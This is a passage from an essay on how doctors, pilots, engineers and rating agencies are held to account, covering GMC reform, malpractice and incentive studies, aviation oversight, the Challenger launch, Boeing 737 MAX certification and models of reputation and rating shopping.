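British doctors regulated themselves through the General Medical Council (GMC) from 1858 until the early 2000s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered hundreds of his patients, and the GMC struck him off the medical register only after a court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2000. The GMC could have stopped him in 1976, when he was convicted of forging prescriptions for an opioid he was addicted to, but it only sent him a warning letter.

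A public inquiry concluded that the GMC had put fairness to doctors ahead of protecting patients wherever its procedures allowed discretion. The inquiry recommended explicit standards and a separate body to decide cases. Doctors used to elect members of the GMC. Now the Privy Council, a formal body of government advisers, appoints them after open competition, and half are lay people. The GMC still investigates complaints, but two case examiners, at most one of them a doctor, must agree on what to do with each one. Serious cases go to the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, whose panels usually consist of a lawyer, another lay person and a doctor. Panel members receive pay and training, and they must follow published guidance on penalties. A separate authority can appeal if it thinks a penalty is too lenient.

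Allensworth and Gallagher compared 218 decisions about doctors by British tribunals in 2019 and 2020 with 264 from Tennessee between 2016 and 2020. The British tribunals stopped the doctor from practising, at least temporarily, in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent in Tennessee. For sexual misconduct, the figures were 95 and 67 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the Tennessee cases include negotiated reprimands for minor offences, while British examiners settle many minor cases before they reach a tribunal.

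The share of doctors who faced serious action was also about two and a half times as large in Tennessee as in Britain. Allensworth and Gallagher suspect the reason is that Tennessee has more misconduct, since its doctors can make money from needless treatment and opioid prescriptions, but they do not know the true rate in either place. The reforms also changed pay, training, guidance and appeals, so the comparison cannot show how much lay members contributed.

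The new tribunals would not necessarily have caught Shipman sooner either, because Britain still relies mainly on complaints, as American boards do. His victims could not complain, and most of their families had no idea anything was wrong.

### What lay people can decide

Licensing gives outsiders a power over professionals that they would otherwise lack. A patient who knows no medicine can file a complaint that ends a surgeon's career, and a legislature can change who hears such complaints. Allensworth and Gallagher argue that lay judges rarely need technical knowledge, because most cases involve plain dishonesty, abuse, or obvious blunders such as fusing the wrong vertebrae. A layperson can see, for example, that a doctor should not sell prescriptions in a car park.

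Other cases do require medical expertise. Negligence and incompetence accounted for 136 of California's 364 actions, more than any other category. To judge such cases, the California board recruits expert reviewers who practise full-time in the state and hold specialist certification. British panels include a doctor and hear expert witnesses. Lay people can run the hearing and choose the penalty, but they still have to ask another surgeon whether an operation fell below the accepted standard.

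## Do professional norms and the threat of lawsuits restrain professionals?

Licensing boards discipline few doctors, and usually only after someone complains, so patients need other protection. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow attributed much of that protection to what people expect of doctors. He started from the difficulty of buying knowledge. A patient pays a doctor to find out what is wrong and what to do about it, but she could judge the advice's value only if she already knew most of it. Serious illness is also too rare in one person's life for her to learn by trial and error.

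Arrow imagined insurance under which a patient would pay according to how much the treatment helped, and the insurer would take on the risk. It would then no longer matter to her that the doctor knew more. No such insurance existed, and Arrow argued that trust filled the gap. People expected doctors to ignore their own income when recommending treatment, and to certify illness truthfully even if the patient would have preferred a lie. Doctors hardly advertised or openly competed on price. Arrow read this as a signal of trustworthiness, since a doctor who visibly chased profit would be hard to trust. He called the duty to give the best care "part of the commodity the physician sells", although buyers cannot inspect that part thoroughly.

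This explains why patients would want such norms better than it explains why doctors would obey them. Arrow conceded that ordinary profit motives reinforced some of the profession's customs, and medical societies used the ban on price competition to stop doctors from bidding for lodge contracts. Patients may also trust safeguards that nobody maintains. According to *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023*, 85 per cent of the British public believe their doctors have taken the oath. Only 70 per cent of medical schools use it, and the General Medical Council keeps no record of who has sworn it.

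### When money pulls the other way

Childbirth is a good test of whether norms hold, because American obstetricians usually earn more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery and have little control over the number of births. In 1996 the economists Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings studied the years from 1970 to 1982, when American fertility fell by 13.5 per cent. If obstetricians were protecting their incomes, caesareans should have risen most in the states where births fell most, and they did. A 10 per cent fall in fertility was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the caesarean rate. But the national rate rose from about 5.5 to 18.5 per cent over the period, so the fall in births accounts for less than one point of a thirteen-point rise.

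Between 1989 and 1996, fertility and caesarean rates both fell by more than a tenth, which seems to contradict the theory. Managed care may explain this, because by then it had removed much of the financial reason to operate. Estimates of how much caesarean rates respond to fees have also shrunk. In 1999, Gruber and two colleagues found that each extra $100 paid for a caesarean raised the rate by 0.7 percentage points. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* repeated the analysis with the same data and found that trends that happened to coincide with the fee changes explained much of the effect. Its estimate was about one percentage point for every $1,000 in current dollars.

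Medicare provided a broader test in 1997, when it merged the 210 areas it used to adjust doctors' fees for local costs into 89. Fees rose in some counties and fell in others for reasons unrelated to what patients there needed. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found that a 2 per cent rise in fees led to about 3 per cent more care, although the long-run estimate is imprecise. If Medicare had been spending $100 in a county, such a rise would bring spending to about $105, with most of the increase coming from extra treatment rather than the higher fee.

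The extra care was concentrated in treatments that doctors could reasonably provide or omit. Cataract surgery and colonoscopies responded strongly to fees, while dialysis and cancer procedures barely responded. Clemens and Gottlieb argue that this is how doctors would behave if they cared about both income and patients, since such doctors would not give someone chemotherapy just because the fee rose. Among heart patients, the extra care had no detectable effect on deaths or heart attacks, though the data could not rule out a modest effect.

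These studies varied what doctors earned. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2013) also varied what patients knew. It matched Californian birth records with medical licences to find mothers who were doctors themselves. These women were 7 per cent less likely to have a caesarean than other educated mothers of similar health, a difference of about 21 in every 1,000 births. In Texas the difference was 8 per cent.

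Almost all of the Californian gap came from operations that obstetricians decided on after labour began, when a patient has no time to read up or ask for a second opinion. Choosing better hospitals explained only about a fifth of the gap in these operations. In Texas, most of the overall gap remained among patients of the same obstetrician. Mothers who were doctors, and their babies, also had fewer of several serious complications, so these mothers do not seem to have avoided surgery by taking greater risks.

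Some Californian hospitals belong to an insurer that pays its doctors a salary, so neither the doctor nor the hospital gains financially from a caesarean. Among mothers who were not doctors, the caesarean rate was about five percentage points lower in these hospitals than elsewhere, but among mothers who were doctors, it was the same in both. The mothers who were not doctors also had more severe tears and haemorrhages in the insurer's hospitals, which suggests that pay may have led to too few caesareans there and too many elsewhere.

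It is hard to know whether the doctors who gave birth argued with their obstetricians or whether the obstetricians behaved better because a colleague would notice. Either way, these women benefited from being able to judge the advice. Most patients can't judge it. Arrow thought that professional norms made up for this, but in these hospitals they did so only partly.

### Test patients and oaths

Researchers can tell whether a recommended treatment is unnecessary by using a test patient whose condition they already know, whereas birth records don't show whether any particular operation was unnecessary. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one such patient to 180 Swiss dentists for *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020). According to The Journalist's Resource, he was a man in his twenties with a recent X-ray and one superficial cavity, for which Swiss guidelines recommend brushing and another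 check after a year. Twenty-eight per cent of the dentists recommended treatment he did not need. Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to do so, which fits the finding that obstetricians operated more when they had fewer births to attend.

Nearly three-quarters of the dentists gave up an easy fee, and professional norms may be one reason. Li, Casalino and colleagues (2022) found in *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* that doctors were twice as likely to be altruistic as the other groups in the study. Medicine may attract generous people or make people more generous, and a comparison between groups cannot distinguish between these explanations.

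Researchers can test the effect of the norm itself by reminding only some people of it. In *Professional norms and physician behavior*, Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter (2014) had 132 German medical students divide money in games that did not mention medicine. Before the games, 37 randomly chosen students read a modern version of the Hippocratic Oath in a survey question. In the simplest games, each student had 15 tokens and could give up to ten of them to benefit someone else. Students who had read the oath gave 48 per cent of the maximum, compared with 33 per cent for those who had not.

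In other games, three bystanders paid for what the recipient got. Students who had read the oath were also more generous here, by about 25 per cent on average, and the bystanders lost more. The oath commits doctors to putting the patient first and does not mention whoever pays the bill, so a doctor who follows it faithfully may order expensive treatment that does little good. The stakes were tiny, with average earnings of about €6, and the students had read the oath only minutes earlier.

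Dutch law requires everyone who works in finance to take the banker's oath. In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022), trained auditors posed as clients and presented 201 financial advisers with a conflict between the client's interests and the bank's. Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the auditor mentioned the oath, though the effect was smaller than Dutch regulators had predicted. All the advisers were supposed to have sworn the oath already, so swearing it had evidently not been enough to stop some of them from putting the bank first. Professional identity can also make people behave worse. Kesternich and colleagues describe an experiment in which employees of a large bank were no more dishonest than other people until the researchers reminded them that they were bankers.

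Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023), in *Why do oaths work?*, distinguish between looking bad to the other party, to an audience and to oneself after breaking an oath. The first two matter only if someone else notices the breach. Patients rarely can, so unless colleagues see the work, know what it should look like and disapprove, only the doctor's conscience upholds the norm.

Professional norms can help the experts who ignore them. In a theoretical model, *Doing Less for More* (2025) finds that clients can end up worse off when a larger share of experts is honest. Clients become more willing to accept whatever an expert recommends, which gives the remaining dishonest experts more reason to cheat.

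### From injury to payment

A lawsuit can punish a doctor whom conscience and colleagues have failed to restrain, but only if the patient is injured, suspects that her care rather than her illness caused the injury, and finds a lawyer. American malpractice lawyers usually take a share of the award, often a third, so small claims are not worth their time. A case with an even chance of winning $90,000 would bring the lawyer $15,000 on average, and preparing it could easily cost more.

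The patient must also prove negligence by showing that the doctor fell below the standard of competent colleagues and that this caused the injury. She normally needs another doctor to testify to both. Courts therefore take much of their standard from the profession's customs, and a harmful habit that most doctors share may not count as negligence. Most successful claims settle before trial, and the doctor's insurer usually pays the settlement and the legal costs.

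The Harvard Medical Practice Study measured how often negligent injuries led to malpractice claims. Its reviewers examined the records of more than 30,000 patients who had been in New York hospitals in 1984. They judged that medical care had injured nearly 4 per cent of them and that about a quarter of those injuries were due to negligence. The researchers then searched the state's malpractice claims for these patients. Of 280 patients with negligent injuries, only eight had filed a claim. After adjusting for sampling, the researchers estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of negligent injuries led to a claim. Most of the claims they found did not involve an injury that the reviewers considered negligent. Doctors who review records often disagree about negligence, but that could hardly explain so large a gap between negligent injuries and claims.

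Suppose that 2 per cent of negligent injuries lead to a claim and half of those claims to a payment. A mistake that costs a patient $300,000 then costs the doctor and the insurer $3,000 on average. In general, if a payment follows with probability *p*, the damages would have to be

loss / *p*

for the careless side to expect to bear the whole loss. With *p* at 0.01, they would have to be $30 million. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, applies the same reasoning to contracts in which an expert promises to pay if the work fails. He points out that courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce damages that the parties have multiplied to make up for the difficulty of proving fault. In his analysis, a promise to pay means little unless a claim is worth bringing, the client can prove fault and the expert is solvent. It also means little if the state or an insurance pool bears the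 cost instead.

Insurance ensures that injured patients are paid, but it also protects doctors from most of the bill. American insurers have usually set premiums by specialty and location more than by a doctor's own record. A claim still takes up the doctor's time, causes distress and, if it leads to a payment, is recorded in the National Practitioner Data Bank. Evidently this does not keep some doctors from facing repeated claims. In 2016 David Studdert and colleagues used the Data Bank to study about 66,000 claims paid over ten years. About 1 per cent of all doctors accounted for 32 per cent of the claims, and each of those doctors had at least two. If the claims had been spread at random among some 900,000 doctors, those with two or more would have accounted for only about 7 per cent. Specialty explains some of the clustering, since surgeons and obstetricians face more claims than psychiatrists,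 but doctors with several past claims remained much more likely to face another after the researchers adjusted for it.

### Does the threat improve care?

Bauer cites a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues in which liability was very effective at restraining sellers of credence goods, while letting buyers verify which service they had received had little effect. But liability in that experiment meant that the rules did not allow a seller to provide less than the buyer needed, so buyers did not have to notice an injury, hire a lawyer or prove anything.

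The American military offered a partial test of how doctors behave when patients cannot sue them. Soldiers on active duty could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their families could, and so could soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared these groups in a 2019 study, using the closure of some base hospitals, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors who can be sued therefore seem to order some tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves. But military doctors treated soldiers and families in the same hospitals, and probably did not change all their habits from one patient to the next. Their superiors, colleagues and consciences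 could also still restrain them.

In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and the quality of care. Most found no link between the risk of being sued and outcomes such as deaths, avoidable hospital stays or injuries at birth. Nearly all of this research compares places or periods with somewhat more or less liability, often before and after a state limited damages. It is good evidence that making lawsuits a little more threatening does not make care much better, but it provides much less evidence about what would happen if nobody could sue.

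How the law assigns blame may matter more than how heavy a penalty it threatens. Under an older American rule, a patient injured by several parties could collect the whole award from any one of them, so a rich hospital might have to pay for harm that was mostly a doctor's fault. Some states changed the rule so that each party paid according to its share of the fault. According to Kesternich and colleagues' summary of research by Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod, doctors then performed fewer unnecessary and harmful procedures in childbirth, and complications fell, though infants' health changed little. Liability did some good here because it fell on the person who could have prevented the harm.

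### Money, habit and rule

Someone who distrusts experts could reasonably say that professional norms and the threat of lawsuits fail to restrain them. Johnson and Rehavi cite an estimate that the United States spends up to $210 billion a year on unnecessary care, nearly a tenth of its health spending. Some patients have operations because of how an insurer pays, and most people injured by negligence never make a claim. Obstetricians also have de facto authority in the delivery room, since many mothers who consent to a caesarean would have waited if advised to.

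These distortions have limits. Fees affected the number of cataract removals much more than the number of dialysis treatments. Even where pay had its clearest effect on caesareans, it changed the method of delivery in about one birth in twenty. Much of the remaining variation seems to come from habit. In 2010 the caesarean rate was 22.6 per cent in Alaska and 39.7 per cent in Louisiana, without a matching difference in health outcomes. Clinical and demographic differences have not fully explained such gaps. In all these cases, doctors gained extra income or a more convenient working day. None of the studies found them using patients' dependence to direct other parts of patients' lives. When the profession sought power over insurance and legislation, it used money, organisation and, in Saskatchewan, a strike.

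Norms and lawsuits probably explain part of these limits. Both work best when harm is obvious and doctors agree on what they should have done, which is also where pay had the least effect. But insurers also limit what doctors can charge for, and doctors have limited time. Dentists with full waiting rooms recommended less unnecessary treatment, perhaps because they had no time to provide it. More capacity or skill may not help clients. *Doing Less for More* models an expert who may deliberately do too little for a client who is likely to come back, and improving the expert's diagnostic ability and capacity can make this more common. Hanson had challenged his critics to produce models in which more capable agents cause more trouble. This model comes close, although clients could still be better off overall if the abler expert also cured more of them.

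## Why do pilots and engineers not rule the people who rely on them?

Airline passengers depend on their pilots more completely than most patients depend on their doctors, though only for a few hours. Passengers cannot leave, ask for a second opinion or fly the aircraft themselves. The law also requires them to obey the captain's safety instructions. Yet none of this gives captains influence over passengers' money, votes or opinions.

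In Emerson's theory, power comes from being able to refuse something that other people need, and a pilot in flight can refuse very little. Suppose a captain announced at 10,000 metres that he would not land until every passenger had paid him $1,000. He would be aboard when the plane ran out of fuel, the first officer could land instead, and the police could arrest him at the gate. His task is also narrow, because the airline chooses the destination and air traffic controllers assign the route and altitude.

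### What keeps pilots careful

Pilots with no power over their passengers could still be careless with their lives. Everyone hears about a crash, whereas a patient may never learn that a filling was needless. But crashes are so rare that a safe landing is very weak evidence of careful flying. Suppose that careful pilots crash once in ten million flights and careless ones once in a million, and that taking care costs a pilot the equivalent of $10 a flight. By the formula for agency rent, an airline that saw only whether the aircraft landed would have to pay a bonus of

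$10 / 0.0000009 ≈ $11 million

for every safe landing.

Pilots take care for far less, partly because they would die in the crash too. If a pilot valued her life at $13 million, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation puts on preventing a death, carelessness would cost her $11.70 a flight on average and save her $10. On these invented figures, sharing the risk is barely enough to make her careful. It does not deter a pilot who wants to die. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden his illness from the airline locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in France, killing all 150 people on board.

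Airlines monitor how pilots fly as well as whether they arrive. Written checklists and procedures cover each phase of a flight, so the second pilot can tell when the first deviates from them. Many airlines also analyse recordings of routine flights, and a pilot who approaches a runway too fast may have to explain it even if no passenger noticed. Pilots must show every six to twelve months, usually in a simulator, that they can still handle emergencies, whereas most surgeons never have to operate in front of an examiner after they qualify.

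Procedures work only if junior crew members dare to invoke them. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether another jumbo jet was still on the runway, and the captain dismissed the question. The two planes collided, killing 583 people. Airlines have since trained junior crew to challenge captains and captains to listen.

### Investigating crashes and near misses

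An international treaty sets the rules for investigating accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may take part. Investigators secure the wreckage, read the flight data and cockpit voice recorders, interview witnesses and publish a report meant to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it can criticise the FAA as well as pilots and manufacturers. But it can only recommend changes, and it relies on manufacturers and airlines for much of its technical help.

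Many countries do not complete accident reports as the treaty requires. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that investigators had done so for only 63 per cent of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023. The figure was 81 per cent in Russia and its neighbours and 19 per cent in Africa.

Near misses can reveal the same dangers as crashes, but usually only the crew knows that a near miss happened. In 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same chart and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

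The FAA responded by paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system, which opened in 1976. A pilot who strays from an assigned height, for example, can send NASA an account of what happened. Analysts may call her for details before they remove her name and add the report to a public database. If the mistake was accidental and she reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. The system excludes crimes and accidents. Pilots risk little by reporting, and the FAA learns about errors it would otherwise have missed.

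These institutions have a very good safety record, although much of this is due to better aircraft and navigation equipment. The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, counted 85 accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, down from 95 the year before. Only four were fatal, about one for every nine million departures, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. IATA, which uses a different definition, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal. Its longer-term figures are more informative than one year's deaths. They show a fall from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

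### The controllers who walked out

Air traffic controllers can walk off the job, which pilots cannot do in mid-flight. On 3 August 1981, about 13,000 of the roughly 17,000 controllers in the United States went on strike. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization, wanted a $10,000 raise for every controller, a 32-hour week instead of 40 hours, and better early retirement terms. The government estimated the cost of these demands at about $770 million and had offered about $40 million. Federal employees had no legal right to strike. President Ronald Reagan, whom the union had endorsed the year before, gave the strikers 48 hours to return and then dismissed 11,345 who had not.

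The FAA had prepared for a strike. About 3,000 supervisors, most of them former controllers, went back to directing traffic alongside the staff who had stayed and several hundred military controllers. The FAA told airlines to cancel about half of their peak-hour flights at the busiest airports, left more space between aircraft, and held flights on the ground when the route ahead was full. Within weeks, airlines were flying roughly three-quarters of their normal schedules. The NTSB judged the reduced system safe but warned about fatigue among the remaining controllers.

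The airlines lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and many controllers worked six-day weeks. The FAA kept limits on traffic at major airports for more than two years and took much longer to rebuild an experienced workforce. The strikers fared worse. They lost their careers and were barred from working for the FAA again until 1993, and their union lost its right to represent anyone.

Unlike the controllers, Saskatchewan's striking doctors had at least won generous terms. One difference is that hospitals must still treat emergencies during a strike, while airlines can cancel flights. The controllers also lacked allies. If airline pilots had refused to fly without them, the supervisors would have had no traffic to direct, but the pilots kept flying. The slow recovery shows that the country did need its controllers. But it could manage without most of them for longer than they could go without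 their jobs, and enough people outside the strike already knew the work.

### The night before Challenger

People who don't have to obey experts may also ignore their advice. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would make the rubber rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal them. On the coldest previous launch, at about 12°C, hot gas had leaked past one of the rings. Thiokol recommended waiting until it was at least that warm, but the forecast for that night was well below freezing.

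NASA's managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, because rings had also been damaged on a warm day. One asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the conference call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. A senior manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to approve the launch, and the engineers were not given a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

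The engineers' charts could have presented a stronger case, but they concentrated on flights with damaged rings and left out most of the undamaged ones. When the presidential commission that investigated the disaster compared all the flights, it found that rings had suffered heat damage on all four launches below about 18°C, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision to launch had never heard about the engineers' objections.

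In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that both engineers and managers had for years treated damage to the rings as an acceptable risk, and that the managers broke no rules that night. Her account explains why the engineers' late objection seemed weak to the managers, but the engineers were right and could not stop the launch. Airlines, by contrast, let a captain refuse to take off in an aircraft she thinks unsafe. Her refusal delays one flight and gives her no say over anything else the airline does.

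### Boeing checks its own aircraft

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. Under the current programme, a unit inside the company represents the agency (FAA, 2026). A Boeing engineer in this unit examines a test or calculation, decides whether it meets the rules and signs on the FAA's behalf, though Boeing pays her salary. The FAA can keep the most important decisions for itself. While the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, which it approved in March 2017, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had roughly 45.

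The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it handle differently in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key FAA engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not.

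Boeing had a reason to make MCAS seem minor. It wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. The FAA did not require it and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by Democratic staff, describes how an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the tail motor, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had cut the power. The next day, another crew counteracted MCAS more than twenty times before the same aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

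In December, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency had already ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people and bringing the total death toll to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

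### What the regulator did not know

Technical experts from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities examined the 737 MAX's approval in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to the trade publication AIN (2019), they found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly and that Boeing staff doing work delegated by the FAA faced "undue pressures". PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel also concluded that Boeing had withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system.

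The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal auditor, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Yet Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process. The House committee took this as evidence against the process itself, since an aircraft that met the rules had crashed twice in five months. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that one of the delegated staff had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but had not passed them on to the FAA.

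A regulator with few engineers has to choose which parts of an aircraft to examine closely. If it relies on the manufacturer's description to choose, the manufacturer can avoid scrutiny of a dangerous part by making it sound routine. The FAA kept its formal authority over the MAX, but Boeing had considerable de facto authority over what the FAA examined. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted when MCAS failed.

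Boeing's advantage came largely from information the FAA lacked. Once the FAA, foreign regulators and congressional investigators studied MCAS closely, they could understand what was wrong with it. The House committee alone received about 600,000 pages of records. But these investigations were possible only because two aircraft had already crashed. Ignorance also does not explain why the FAA let the MAX keep flying after its own analysis in December 2018.

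### Penalties without a trial

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company behaved well for three years. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only employee to stand trial, a former test pilot.

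The case then ended without a corporate trial, according to the timeline in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2024 the department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. The department then made a new agreement not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. Boeing promised another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025).

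Some victims' families challenged the agreements. The Fifth Circuit rejected their challenge in March, holding that their objections to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended it (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). Their lawyer complained that the same court had called the challenge premature in 2023 (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The families asked the full court to review the ruling (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

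Families have also received money. A fund of $444.5 million, or about $1.3 million for each person who died, was ready to begin payments in September 2026, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026). An earlier fund held $500 million. Juries can award a family much more. One gave a UN engineer's family $29 million, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than its criminal fines.

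### Delegation returns

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025 it began a test in which Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA found that production quality was similar whoever issued them, and in July 2026 it returned the work to Boeing. This is reasonable evidence that Boeing's staff can check whether an aircraft matches its approved design. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would report a dangerous design, which was the problem with MCAS.

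Regulators elsewhere often have even less expertise. ICAO lists a shortage of qualified technical staff among the main weaknesses in national safety oversight. The FAA did more of the work itself on the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, and approval took almost a decade. In its August statement, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical systems.

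## Does competition among experts keep them honest?

Boeing pays its own engineers to check its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts and the agencies that rate their debt, but these are separate firms that compete with rivals for the work. Many regulators have hoped that this competition keeps experts honest, because clients can both leave an expert who cheats and warn others.

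### What a good name is worth

Suppose that clients' trust brings an expert a profit of *r* a year. She can cheat once for an immediate gain, and clients discover it with probability *q*. If they do, they leave from the next year on and never return. She also values later money less than money now. If her *discount factor*, *d*, is 0.9, then $100 next year is worth $90 to her today, and $100 the year after is worth $81. Losing her good name therefore costs her

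*dr* + *d*²*r* + *d*³*r* + … = *dr* / (1 − *d*),

and she stays honest as long as

one-time gain < *q* × *dr* / (1 − *d*).

With *r* at 10 and *d* at 0.9, the threshold is 90 if clients are certain to find out, so only a gain of more than nine years' profit would tempt her. If *q* is 0.1, the threshold is 9, which is less than one year's profit. Sellers of credence goods are in roughly that position. Delay also weakens the threat. If clients are certain to find out but take ten years, the threshold is about 35, and if they take twenty, it is about 12.

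Competition lets clients punish a dishonest expert by going to someone else, whereas a monopolist who cheats may lose very little. But competition also pushes down fees, and with them *r*. If *r* falls from 10 to 2, the threshold when detection is certain falls from 90 to 18, and an expert who barely breaks even has little to lose from a damaged reputation. Experts may therefore be most honest when competition is moderate.

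The formula also applies to an expert whose clients want her to lie. A surveyor known for overlooking damp will do well with people selling houses. Her *r* is then the profit from that reputation, and she would lose it by becoming honest.

### When the borrower picks the judge

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay and grade them from AAA down to D. Regulations bar some investors from holding bonds graded below BBB−, the lowest "investment grade", so a small difference in rating can matter a great deal to a borrower. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) describes how agencies once sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging borrowers instead, around the time cheap photocopying let investors easily share ratings without paying. Borrowers now pay for the ratings and want high ones, while investors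 want accurate ones.

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency reports a bond's true quality plus its own random error, which follows a bell curve centered on zero. A borrower obtains two ratings and publishes the better one. The midpoint of the two is right on average, and the better rating exceeds it by half the gap between them. The published rating is therefore too high by an average of 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations of the error. With three agencies, it is too high by 0.85 on average.

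If rating errors have a standard deviation of two notches, a company that deserves BB+, just below investment grade, and publishes the highest of three ratings will on average publish one about 1.7 notches too high. That makes its bonds look safe enough for a cautious pension fund. Investors who could see all three ratings could average them instead. The average would have no bias, and its typical error would be over 40 per cent smaller than that of a single rating.

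The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp analysed this kind of *rating shopping* in 2009. In their model the agencies are honest, and the bias comes from borrowers choosing which ratings to publish. When an asset is simple, the agencies mostly agree, so borrowers gain little from asking several. The agencies disagree more about complex assets, so borrowers gain more from shopping and published ratings become more inflated. Investors could correct for this if they understood how borrowers had selected the ratings, but some do not.

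*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) also allows agencies to lie. An agency gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, then proposes a rating to the issuer, which pays only if it chooses to publish the rating. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. The agency inflates its rating when the extra fee it can charge exceeds the expected cost of being caught, much as in the reputation formula. This is more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose bad ratings.

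In this model, two honest agencies serve investors worse than one. Suppose an honest agency mistakes a bad investment for a good one 20 per cent of the time. A second agency raises the issuer's chance of getting at least one favourable report on a bad investment from 20 to 36 per cent, and the issuer can hide an unfavourable one. Two honest agencies are still better than a single dishonest one, but in the model that comparison arises only when few investors are trusting. Bolton and colleagues find that investors would do better if issuers had to buy both ratings, since neither agency's pay would then depend on its verdict.

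### Fitch against Moody's and S&P

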